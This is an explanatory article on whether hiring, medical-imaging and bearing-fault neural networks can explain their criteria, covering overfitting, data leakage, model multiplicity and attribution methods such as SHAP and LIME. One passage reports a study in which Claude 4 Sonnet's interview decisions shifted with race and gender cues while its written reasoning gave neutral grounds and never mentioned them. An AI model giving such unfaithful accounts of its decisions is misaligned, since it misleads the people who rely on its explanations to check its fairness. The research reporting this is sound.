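# Can neural networks that rank job candidates or diagnose patients and machines explain their criteria?

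## What it means for a scoring model to justify its criteria

Neural networks are computer programs that learn to make predictions from examples. Employers use them to rank job applicants, hospitals use them to look for disease in medical images, and factories use them to catch faults in machinery. In each case, the network takes in a description of a case and produces a score that somebody acts on. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that leads from the description to the score, and the rule consists of thousands or even billions of unlabeled numbers. Any property of the case that the score depends on is a criterion of the model, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to find out what the criteria are. Whether a criterion is a good reason for the decision is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

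A scoring model takes in data about a person or machine and returns a number. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a large language model (a neural network that learns from text), score about 361,000 made-up résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. A network that reads chest X-rays receives each image as a grid of brightness values and returns a number between 0 and 1 for "pneumonia". A network that monitors a motor receives thousands of vibration readings a second from a sensor on the housing, and its output represents the chance that a bearing has a fault.

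Good reasons are easiest to define for the bearing, because mechanics predicts what a fault should look like. Each time a ball rolls over a crack in the fixed outer ring, it knocks. A simple bearing knocks (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D) times per second, where n is the number of balls, f the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle the balls run on. With nine balls, 30 turns a second and balls a fifth as wide as the circle, that makes 108 knocks a second. A network whose score depends on knocks at that rate is using a real sign of damage. Radiologists have a similar but less exact sign, because pneumonia fills parts of the lung with fluid and those parts look paler on the image. For hiring, the nearest equivalent is a list of what the job requires, but people disagree about such lists.

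### How a network reaches a score

For comparison, a points table is a readable model, meaning that a person can inspect its whole scoring rule. Suppose an employer gives 6 points for each year of relevant experience, up to ten years, 25 for a required certificate and 15 for a work history without gaps. An applicant with eight years, the certificate and no gaps gets 48 + 25 + 15 = 88. Anyone who thinks the 15 points are unfair to parents can object to that specific criterion.

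A neural network can take in the same three facts. Let x be experience in decades, let c be 1 for applicants with the certificate and 0 for the rest, and let g be 1 for applicants with a gap and 0 for the rest. A tiny two-layer network, with weights made up for the purpose, might then compute:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + c − g − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x + c + g − 0.5)

score = 100 ÷ (1 + exp(2h₂ − 2h₁))

The first layer has two units, h₁ and h₂. Each multiplies the three inputs by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The second layer combines the outputs of the two units and maps the result to the range from 0 to 100.

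In this network, the certificate raises the score of an applicant with eight years and no gap from 77 to 96. It lowers the score of an applicant with two years and a gap from 35 to 7, even though c has the same weight, plus one, in both units. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) proposes that an adequate explanation should at least relate inputs to predictions well enough to answer whether, say, belonging to a minority makes a loan recommendation more or less likely. The certificate's effect depends on the applicant's other inputs, and working out how takes some algebra. This can be done on paper with three inputs, but an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and a single pixel means nothing by itself.

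In a real network, training sets the weights. They usually start out random. The training program runs a labelled example through the network, compares the score with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives 0.77 to an applicant whom the firm in fact hired, the loss is 0.26; if the firm turned that applicant down, the loss is 1.47. Calculus then supplies the slope of the loss for every weight, and the program takes a small step downhill:

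new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Training goes through all the examples many times, shifting the network's weights towards patterns that lower the loss. No step checks whether a pattern is a good reason for hiring anyone.

A threshold turns a score into a decision. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants from 0 to 1 on how they play a set of online games. Under the vendor's standard rule, a score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend". That happened to 41.8% of applications on average, and a hiring manager is unlikely to look at those again. Bommasani and colleagues describe the models as classifiers and do not specify neural networks, but a threshold works the same way on any score.

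Small differences in score can matter near the cutoff. In the experiment by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored Black men an average of 0.3 points lower, out of 100, than white men with otherwise similar résumés. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of all the résumés would reach, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass. The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so presumably a small share of the résumés lost five points and the rest lost none. The choice of 80 also needs a separate justification, because explaining the scores does not explain why the cutoff should be there.

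### Underfitting and overfitting

Developers hold back some of the labelled cases during training to find out whether a model has learned anything useful. The training error is the share of training cases the model gets wrong, and the test error is the share of held-back cases it gets wrong.

A model underfits when its rule is too crude to capture the real pattern. A bearing monitor that uses only loudness will miss quiet faults and raise alarms over loud but healthy machines. It might, for example, misclassify 30% of its training records and 31% of new ones. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of the training cases that do not hold for new ones. A monitor with enough weights can memorise the random noise in every training record, and might then misclassify only 1% of those records but 28% of new ones. A correct explanation of an overfitted model may therefore describe only noise.

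A low test error does not prove that a model's criterion is sound. If engineers recorded all the damaged bearings on one test rig and the healthy ones elsewhere, the hum of that rig predicts the label in both the training records and the held-back records. A model that relies on the hum can pass its test, but its criterion is worthless in any other factory. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut and have found shortcuts in real models.

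### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, while a justification shows that the criterion behind the output is a good reason for the decision. Tim Miller made nearly the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where a justification gives reasons to think a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it.

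Amazon's experimental recruiting tool shows that a model's criterion can be easy to explain and still be unjustified. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team at the company began building programs in 2014 that gave applicants one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to handle some 50,000 terms. They marked résumés down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Identifying the word and the direction in which it moved the score explains the criterion clearly but does not justify it, since no software job requires that an applicant has never captained a women's chess club. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources. Amazon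 replied that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by sounding convincing but being false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. If Dastin's sources were right, the account of Amazon's model is faithful, though the criterion was bad. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found plausible explanations that left out the real criterion. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had language models decide whom to interview, changing only the cues to race and gender on otherwise identical résumés. In one setting, Anthropic's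 Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11% more often. Karvonen and Marks read the model's written reasoning for the 63 résumés on which changing the cue changed the decision. It gave ordinary, neutral-sounding grounds for each decision and never mentioned race or gender.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explanation. As an example of the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation. They think this may be worse than any other outcome. They also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will ever exist, and would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with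 Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can still assess faithfulness only through indirect proxies, and that the results vary by task and model.

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that lists of weights and formulas do little for loan applicants, to whom EU law gives a right to an explanation. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired, and Górski wants the same from a bank. He is surely right about the weights, but a bank that puts together good reasons after the fact has shown only that somebody could have refused the loan on those grounds. If the model actually based its decision on postcode, it will also refuse the next applicant from that postcode, and the bank will give a new set of reasons. To defend the model's own criterion, the bank has to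 know what it is, which requires a reasonably faithful explanation.

### What the label measures

Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model doesn't show what the model is accurate about. That depends on the label it was trained to predict, which in hiring is rarely whether someone did the job well. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company. They defined a good applicant as one the company would hire after an interview, because the company had trouble finding people it could hire and interviews took up its skilled staff's time. They had little information on how people performed once hired. The company rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, so those applicants have no label, and it hired one in ten of those it interviewed. A model trained on such data learns to predict the company's decisions, so if interviewers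 favored squash players, playing squash would be an accurate predictor even if it had no bearing on the job.

The label still carries some information about job performance. For the few employees with performance ratings and promotion records, Li and colleagues found that higher model scores were associated with better results, though they call this evidence noisy. But the label does not determine the criteria. Two of their models did far better than the human screeners by the company's own standard, the share of selected applicants who are hired, yet they shortlisted very different people. An estimated 32% of the applicants picked by the standard model, a form of logistic regression and so much simpler than a neural network, would be hired, compared with 10% for the screeners. This model also cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview from 9.4% to 4.2%.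 The second model gave extra credit to applicants about whom the data left more uncertainty. Its estimated hiring rate was 27%, and the share of Black and Hispanic applicants rose to 24.3%.

The pymetrics models used current employment in a role as their label. They learned to tell at least 50 current employees from random profiles in the vendor's database, so a high score means that an applicant plays the games the way current staff do. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that labels based on behaviour, such as clicks and applications, mix up whether people saw a job, wanted it and could do it. GPT-3.5, in the résumé experiment, had no hiring label. It had learned from general text, and the basic instruction specified only the job title, so nobody had defined what a score of 80 was supposed to predict.

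Hospitals and factories face milder versions of this problem. A label from a radiologist's report records what the radiologist thought. Engineers often label bearing data by damaging the bearings on purpose, so they know the labels are correct, but a machined notch may not behave like years of wear.

### Kinds of evidence

Zhao and Wei arrange the evidence on recruitment systems in steps, where each stronger claim requires new evidence rather than a more generous reading of a weaker result. The same rule is useful for explanations, because different kinds of evidence support quite different claims.

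- Proofs and simulations start from a rule that the researcher already knows. They can show what an explanation method is able to recover in principle, and where it must fail, but not how often real models fall into the bad cases.
- A case report, like the one on Amazon, establishes that a trained model did use a wrong criterion at least once. It gives no rate.
- In controlled tests, researchers change one property of a case, or plant a criterion in the model on purpose, and check whether the output or the explanation changes with it. This is the best evidence about causes, for the models and data in the test.
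- Comparisons with readable models show how much accuracy, if any, an organisation gives up by choosing a rule that people can inspect. Outcome testing asks whether the decisions turn out well, and can do so even when nobody knows the criteria.
- Experiments with users show whether people decide better with an explanation in front of them. They cannot show that the explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful one can also help if it happens to look worse whenever the model is wrong.
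- Audits, lawsuits and mandatory disclosures concern real applicants and patients. They can reveal who gets turned away, usually without revealing the criterion responsible.

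## Theory and simulation: how underfitting and overfitting obscure what a model learned

Nobody knows the correct rule for hiring or diagnosis, so it is easiest to check what a model has learned in a simulation, where the researcher wrote the rule.

### Underfitting: a rule that is right for nobody

Suppose a certificate is worth 4 points to junior applicants, who have little else to show, and nothing to senior ones. An employer fits a linear model, which adds a fixed number of points for each property, to four equal groups of applicants (juniors and seniors, with and without the certificate). The least-squares fit gives 18 points for seniority and 2 for the certificate, whether its holder is junior or senior.

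| Applicant | Correct score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, no certificate | 60 | 61 |
| Junior, certificate | 64 | 63 |
| Senior, no certificate | 80 | 79 |
| Senior, certificate | 80 | 81 |

Every score is within one point of the correct one, so the model looks fine. The explanation "the certificate adds 2 points" is also faithful, since it describes exactly how the model works. But 2 points is wrong for every applicant with a certificate, because juniors get half of what theirs is worth and seniors get credit for one that is worth nothing. More data would not help, since a linear model cannot make the value of one property depend on another. The 2 also depends on the mix of applicants. If three quarters of them were junior, and certificates were equally common in both groups, the best fit would give 3 points, even though the certificate's value in each group would be the same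 as before.

A neural network can avoid this mistake. In the previous section's tiny network, the certificate raised one applicant's score and lowered another's. But a model flexible enough to treat juniors and seniors differently may also be able to memorise individual cases.

### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which a model can succeed either by detecting faults or by recognising individual bearings. It has 40 samples from each of 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings. Each sample is a list of 51 numbers, representing what a network might extract from a vibration recording. Three of the numbers signal a fault, averaging 1.5 on faulty bearings and 0 on healthy ones. Each of the other 48 identifies a single bearing, averaging 8 on that bearing and 0 on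 the rest, so it doesn't help the model detect faults in bearings it wasn't trained on. Every number includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The three fault signals put a ceiling on the accuracy of any detector that faces new bearings. How much more likely a sample is to come from a faulty bearing than from a healthy one depends only on the sum of the three signals, so a detector loses nothing by averaging them. The average is centred on 1.5 for faulty bearings and on 0 for healthy ones, and the best cutoff lies halfway, at 0.75. Averaging three signals shrinks the noise from 1 to 1/√3, or about 0.577. The cutoff is therefore 0.75 ÷ 0.577 = 1.30 standard deviations from either centre. With Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean,

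maximum accuracy = Φ(1.5 × √3 ÷ 2) = Φ(1.30) = 90.3%

Vieira and colleagues trained two simple models on this data. One was logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 51 numbers by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. The other was a decision tree of depth 3, which classifies a sample using at most three yes-or-no questions. When the test samples came from bearings in the training set, logistic regression scored above 90.3%. No fault detector can score that high on this data, so the model must have been recognising the bearings.

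A short calculation with 24 training bearings, half of them faulty, shows how large the effect can be. A linear rule gives positive weights to the identity numbers of the faulty bearings, negative weights to those of the healthy ones, and some weight to the three fault signals. With well-chosen weights, the rule is right about 98% of the time on fresh samples from the same bearings, but about 79% of the time on new bearings. Averaging the three fault signals works better on new bearings, because the identity numbers add only noise there.

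The tree can memorise less because three questions per sample can single out only a few bearings. As the number of training bearings grows, questions about the fault signals therefore work better. Vieira and colleagues found that the tree beat logistic regression on new bearings once training included four or more bearings. A developer who relied on the flawed test would have picked the wrong model. Adding training bearings also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of test for both models.

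A faithful explanation of the logistic regression would show large weights on the identity numbers, and an engineer who knew what those numbers were would reject the model. The problem is easy to spot here because the researchers labelled the numbers. In a real network, traces of a bearing's identity are mixed in with everything else, and nobody knows the ceiling. The researchers also chose the strength of the identity signal, 8 against 1.5 for the fault signals. The simulation proves that a model can pass a test by recognising bearings, but it can't show whether the monitor on a particular factory's pump does so.

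### The same test on real recordings

Data leakage lets information about the test cases reach the model, which makes test scores too high. It happens easily with bearings. Engineers cut a ten-second recording of a bearing into pieces and shuffle the pieces into a training set and a test set, so most test pieces have near-copies in the training set. Some researchers split by operating condition instead, training at one load and testing at another, but the same physical bearings are still in both sets. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they put images of one patient into both sets.

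Earlier studies had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when the test bearings were new. That doesn't quite prove leakage, because holding back whole bearings also leaves fewer of them to learn from. Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test set. They used a network with about 172,000 weights and three public datasets, from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University. Their measure is the chance that the network scores a recording with a given fault above one without it, averaged over the types of fault. Guessing gives 50%. With raw vibration as the input, the averages were:

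| Dataset | New bearings | Other recordings of training bearings | Held-back ends of training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Case Western | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |

On the Paderborn data, a network barely better than guessing would have passed the usual test with 98.6%. The middle column for Paderborn uses recordings made under an operating condition the network had not seen. The score was also 98.6% with repeat recordings made under a familiar condition. The Ottawa figures rise least in the middle column, probably because the researchers swapped in only some recordings from training bearings and each Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and damaged, so the network can't infer a bearing's condition from its identity.

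In the most striking result, from Case Western, each network trained on one recording of each of three damaged bearings and then scored perfectly on the same bearings at other loads. Vieira and colleagues examined the 15 internal features with the largest weights for each fault type in one of these networks. Recordings of the same bearing produced nearly the same feature values at all four loads, while other bearings with the same fault often produced quite different ones, so the network had mostly learned to recognize those three bearings.

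In a separate evaluation on the Paderborn data, the network with tuned settings fitted its training recordings almost perfectly but still scored only 55% on new bearings, so underfitting does not explain the poor scores. It scored 80% when given an envelope spectrum, which shows how strongly the vibration pulses at each rate. A fault that knocks 108 times a second would stand out in that spectrum, so we can use mechanics to find a better criterion as well as to judge one. Scores also rose with the number of different training bearings, even when the total amount of training stayed the same.

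The original Paderborn study claimed a higher accuracy, 98.3%, with separate bearings for training and testing, and a few later papers report similarly high figures. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. A better network might do well on new bearings, but tests that gave nearly perfect scores to networks that did badly on new bearings would still be flawed. Even a strict split by bearing leaves some problems, since a shortcut such as the hum of one test rig can still predict the label for new bearings.

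Flawed splits are the norm in this field. Vieira and colleagues cite one review in which 40 of 41 studies of the Case Western data were susceptible to this problem, and another that found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. They then checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Five reported a score of 100%, and only one reported less than 97%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were drawn at random, all from one journal, but it gives no sign that the practice is declining. Outside engineering, an earlier survey found leakage affecting at least 294 papers in 17 fields. Some medical models, for instance, predicted high blood pressure from the drugs patients took for it.

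### Equal accuracy, different criteria

Careful researchers can avoid leakage, but even a test without leakage may not show which criterion a model uses, because several criteria can fit the same data equally well.

Suppose engineers recorded all the damaged bearings on one humming test rig. Let x₁ be the strength of the knocking and x₂ the strength of the hum, both 1 in every damaged recording and 0 in every healthy one. The model is score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the target is 1 for damage. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Since the two inputs are always equal, the loss has the same slope for both weights, and training moves them by equal amounts. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 0.5 and 0.5. If they start at 0.9 and −0.3, they end at 1.1 and −0.1. The two models differ only in their random starting point, and both score every collected recording correctly, including those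 held back from training. In a factory without the hum, a damaged bearing scores 0.5 on the first model and 1.1 on the second, so with a cutoff of 0.6 the first model misses it.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman (2001) gave the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a prediction. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest, though each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

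D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem affects large networks built for practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data held back from training. In one experiment, they trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times from different random starts, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human judgments almost equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

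The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to see whether a model treated each profession as closer to "woman" or to "man". The correlation between these results and the real share of women in each job was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation, so the task allowed models to use the gender stereotype but did not require it. An employer who tested one copy of a model for the stereotype would therefore learn little about another copy.

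D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a medical network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions with nearly equal test scores, then altered the records of when blood tests took place and which tests doctors had ordered. These details reflect hospital routine more than kidney health. All the versions did worse on average, but by different amounts. The alterations also flipped some decisions, and in two versions that differed only in their random start, most of the flipped decisions concerned different patients or times. However, removing one doubtful criterion, the time stamps, from a version's training data did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary data.

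An explanation of one trained network may not hold for the next, even if the code and data are identical. If a hospital retrains its model every year, the model's criteria may change each time, and the attributions with them, without any visible change in the test score.

#### When the decisions differ too

Two models with different criteria may still agree about everyone, but *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies cases where they don't. Its smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no properties, with 25 people for each combination. The correct answer is "yes" for people who have exactly one of the two properties. No linear rule can express this, and the best ones get 75 people right. There are four such rules, each wrong about a different group of 25, so any two disagree about 50 people, and everyone's answer depends on which rule is used.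 All four underfit the data and are equally accurate, so which group is misclassified is left to chance.

Marx and colleagues used real data to study linear models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They define two measures over all models whose error is within a set margin of the best model's. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching from the best model to a single other one would reverse. In records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, the best linear model had a training error of 32.7%. With a margin of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity can also differ by race, and in a related dataset on violent crime it was 72.9% for African-American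 defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

Two models from the COMPAS data had the same error rates and agreed about nearly everyone. Yet being 25 or younger added 0.5 points in one model and 10.3 in the other, and they gave opposite predictions for one particular defendant. Both sets of weights are open for inspection, so each explanation is completely faithful to its own model, but the defendant could not learn from either explanation why the court should use that model rather than the other.

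Marx and colleagues searched for the most conflicting model within the margin, which an ordinary developer might never produce. When they instead trained 1,100 models with different settings, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. Accuracy also limits disagreement. With yes-or-no answers, two models differ about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Models with errors of 2% and 3% can differ about at most 5% of people. But this limit applies only to decisions, and only on data like the training data. The two bearing models above made no errors on the rig and still used different criteria.

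The best recent evidence on neural networks comes from medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, only two of 1,000 networks were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group. Even so, the choice of network changed the diagnosis for 1.2% of blood-cell images, the lowest share, and 50% of breast ultrasounds, the highest.

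Failing to tell the networks apart does not show that they are equally good, since some of the test sets were small and accuracy within one group varied by up to 16 percentage points. But a hospital with the same test data could not choose between them any better. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running many networks and sending a case to a doctor when they disagree. This catches arbitrary decisions but misses mistakes that all the networks share. On some images, all 50 networks gave the same wrong answer.

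Disagreement of this kind weakens the justification for a decision even when the explanation is sound. Suppose one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses this example to illustrate what the researchers Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called a "crisis of justifiability". The bank can say why its model refused the loan, but not why it chose that model. The practical effect is less clear when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on this subject has rarely tested whether differences between models affect people's decisions.

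Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are much more optimistic and describe the Rashomon effect as "mostly magic". If many models are equally accurate, an organisation can choose one with better criteria and lose no accuracy, as the kidney model without time stamps suggests. This seems right, but someone has to know which criteria to look for, and even a well-intentioned search may leave more than one model. When Marx and colleagues picked among the COMPAS models by how evenly accurate they were across ethnic groups, they still had 102 models left.

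### When a perfect fit does no harm

Large neural networks can fit every training case perfectly, including cases with wrong labels, and still do well on new ones, so a very close fit is not always a warning sign. Older textbooks describe a different pattern. As a model gets more weights, its test error first falls because it underfits less, then rises as it starts to memorise noise.

This pattern is usually called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, climbs to a peak around the point where the model has just enough weights to fit all the training data, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the first reports to about 1990 and shows the same curve in an ordinary linear model.

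A linear example shows why. Two training cases have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) and labels 1 and 0. A model with two weights can fit both only with weights of 11 and −10. These weights magnify the small difference between the cases, so a new case at (1, 1.3) scores −2. If we add a third input that is 1 for the first case and 0 for the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data, and training that starts from zero settles on the smallest, about 0.05, −0.05 and 1. If the new case's third input is 0.5, it now scores about 0.49, between the two labels. Both models have zero training error, but the one with the extra weight magnifies small differences less.

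Researchers often call this benign overfitting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "benign interpolation" instead, because overfitting normally means that a model does badly on new cases. For linear regression, researchers have proved when a perfect fit is harmless. The conditions concern how the variation in the data is spread over the inputs, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains. For deep networks, one hypothesis is that training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit. There was still no full theory in November 2026, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

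A training error of zero therefore doesn't show that a network has learned only noise. It doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data either, since the Paderborn network fitted its training data almost perfectly and failed on new bearings. The results on benign overfitting concern only accuracy, and only on new cases from the same source as the training data. A network with more weights than training cases can fit them perfectly in many ways, so equally accurate models can use different criteria.

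A larger network does not always make the disagreement worse. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million weights with a related one of 19.5 million. On breast ultrasound, the larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and its copies agreed about as often as the smaller network's did, though not on all the same patients.

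D'Amour and colleagues worked out the effect of excess weights mathematically for a simplified network, in which the first layer stays random and only the second layer learns. Two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same error on ordinary cases. But a small shift in the inputs, tailored to the first layer of one network, roughly triples that network's error and barely changes the other's. They could compute the harmful shift because they had written the true rule themselves. A hospital with an X-ray network has all the weights, but it doesn't have the true rule or a list of the ways in which next year's images will differ from last year's. The theory gives the hospital good reason to expect similar weak spots, but it has to test its own network to find them, using images from other hospitals and images in which only one property has changed.

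## How explanation methods work and what has been proved about them

When training ends, an organisation has a network with known weights but no list of its criteria. Explanation methods try to supply that list, usually for one case at a time. (Language models can also state reasons in words, but no formula ties such a self-explanation to the output.) A hiring rule small enough to check by hand shows what the main methods compute. Let E be a candidate's experience in decades, and let T be 1 if the candidate passed a skills test and 0 otherwise:

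score = 2E + T + 3ET

The last term is an interaction, which makes experience add more to the score of candidates who passed the test. Someone with ten years' experience who passed scores 6. The score would be 2 with the experience alone, 1 with the test alone, and 0 with neither. Because the whole formula is known, any differences between the methods come from what they measure.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one property and records how far the score falls. If f is the model, x the case, and x₋ᵢ the same case with a neutral value in place of property i, then

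attribution of i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Experience gets 6 − 1 = 5 and the test gets 6 − 2 = 4. These add up to 9, although the score is only 6, because removing either property also removes the 3 points for having both, so those points are counted twice. The total can also be too low. Suppose a job requires either of two certificates and an applicant has both. Removing just one changes nothing, so each certificate gets zero, although the applicant would fail with neither.

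In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the network's score at each position. Colouring each position by how far the score fell gives a heatmap. But a network that reads chest X-rays was probably never trained on one with a grey square on it, so the square itself may cause some of the fall, in addition to the loss of the part of the lung it covers.

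### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program makes variants of the case with some properties switched off, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

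Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the variants, π(z) is the weight of a variant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. If g is linear, its coefficients are the attributions.

The candidate above has four variants, counting the original. If each removed property halves a variant's weight, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best linear fit (with no penalty) gives 4 points for experience and 3 for the test. Equal weights would give 3.5 and 2.5. If the weights fall very steeply, the results approach 5 and 4, the same as occlusion. The user or the software's default sets the steepness, and no property of the model determines which choice is right.

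LIME's linear model underfits, much as the certificate model in the previous section did. With the halved weights, it predicts 5.67 instead of 6 for the candidate and −1.33 instead of 0 for someone with neither property.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time in a random order. Each receives the amount by which the total rises when they join, averaged over all orders:

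φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S without member i, v(S) is what S earns, and n is the total number of members. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

To explain a model, researchers treat the properties as members and the score as the earnings. They then have to define v(S), the score when only the properties in S are known, because a network can't run with missing inputs. The usual solution, described in *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is to keep the known properties fixed, fill in the others from a collection of background cases, and average the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee built this into a tool called SHAP in 2017, and people often call the resulting attributions SHAP values.

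Take a background consisting of one candidate with no experience and no test pass. Experience adds 2 points if it joins first and 5 if it joins after the test, for an average of 3.5. The test adds 1 or 4, for an average of 2.5. The two attributions add up to 6, the whole difference between the candidate and the background. This always holds, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out:

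f(x) = φ₁ + … + φₙ + average score of the background

SHAP owes much of its standing to a theorem by Lundberg and Lee, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. It concerns methods that explain a score as a sum with one number per property, and lists three conditions:

- The numbers add up to the model's output.
- A missing property gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a property contributes more, or the same, its number does not fall.

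Only Shapley values meet all three. But the theorem takes v as given, and different choices of v lead to different Shapley values.

The choice of background can change the whole explanation. If the background is someone with ten years' experience who failed the test, our candidate's experience gets 0 and the test gets 4. If the background contains equal numbers of both kinds of people, experience gets 1.75 and the test 3.25, so the test now ranks first. The background is often a random sample, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different samples can therefore explain the same case differently. Filling in values from other people can also create impossible cases, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the average includes the model's output for these cases.

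Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 30 properties there are more than a billion subsets, and an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels. Computing the values is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. SHAP can compute exact values for linear and some other simple models, but it has to estimate them for most networks.

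### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The same calculus gives the slope of the score with respect to each input, called the gradient. For our candidate, the slope is 2 + 3T = 5 for experience and 1 + 3E = 4 for the test. These match the occlusion results only because this score changes in a straight line when one property changes. Many real scores level off near the top, where the slope is close to zero even for properties that raised the score a lot.

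Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline b to the case x. Their method is called integrated gradients:

attribution of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at b + a(x − b)) da

On the path from (0, 0) to our candidate, E and T both equal a. The slope for experience is 2 + 3a, which averages 3.5, and the slope for the test is 1 + 3a, which averages 2.5. These averages equal the Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. For the score E × E × T, integrated gradients give ⅔ to experience and ⅓ to the test, while Shapley values give each ½.

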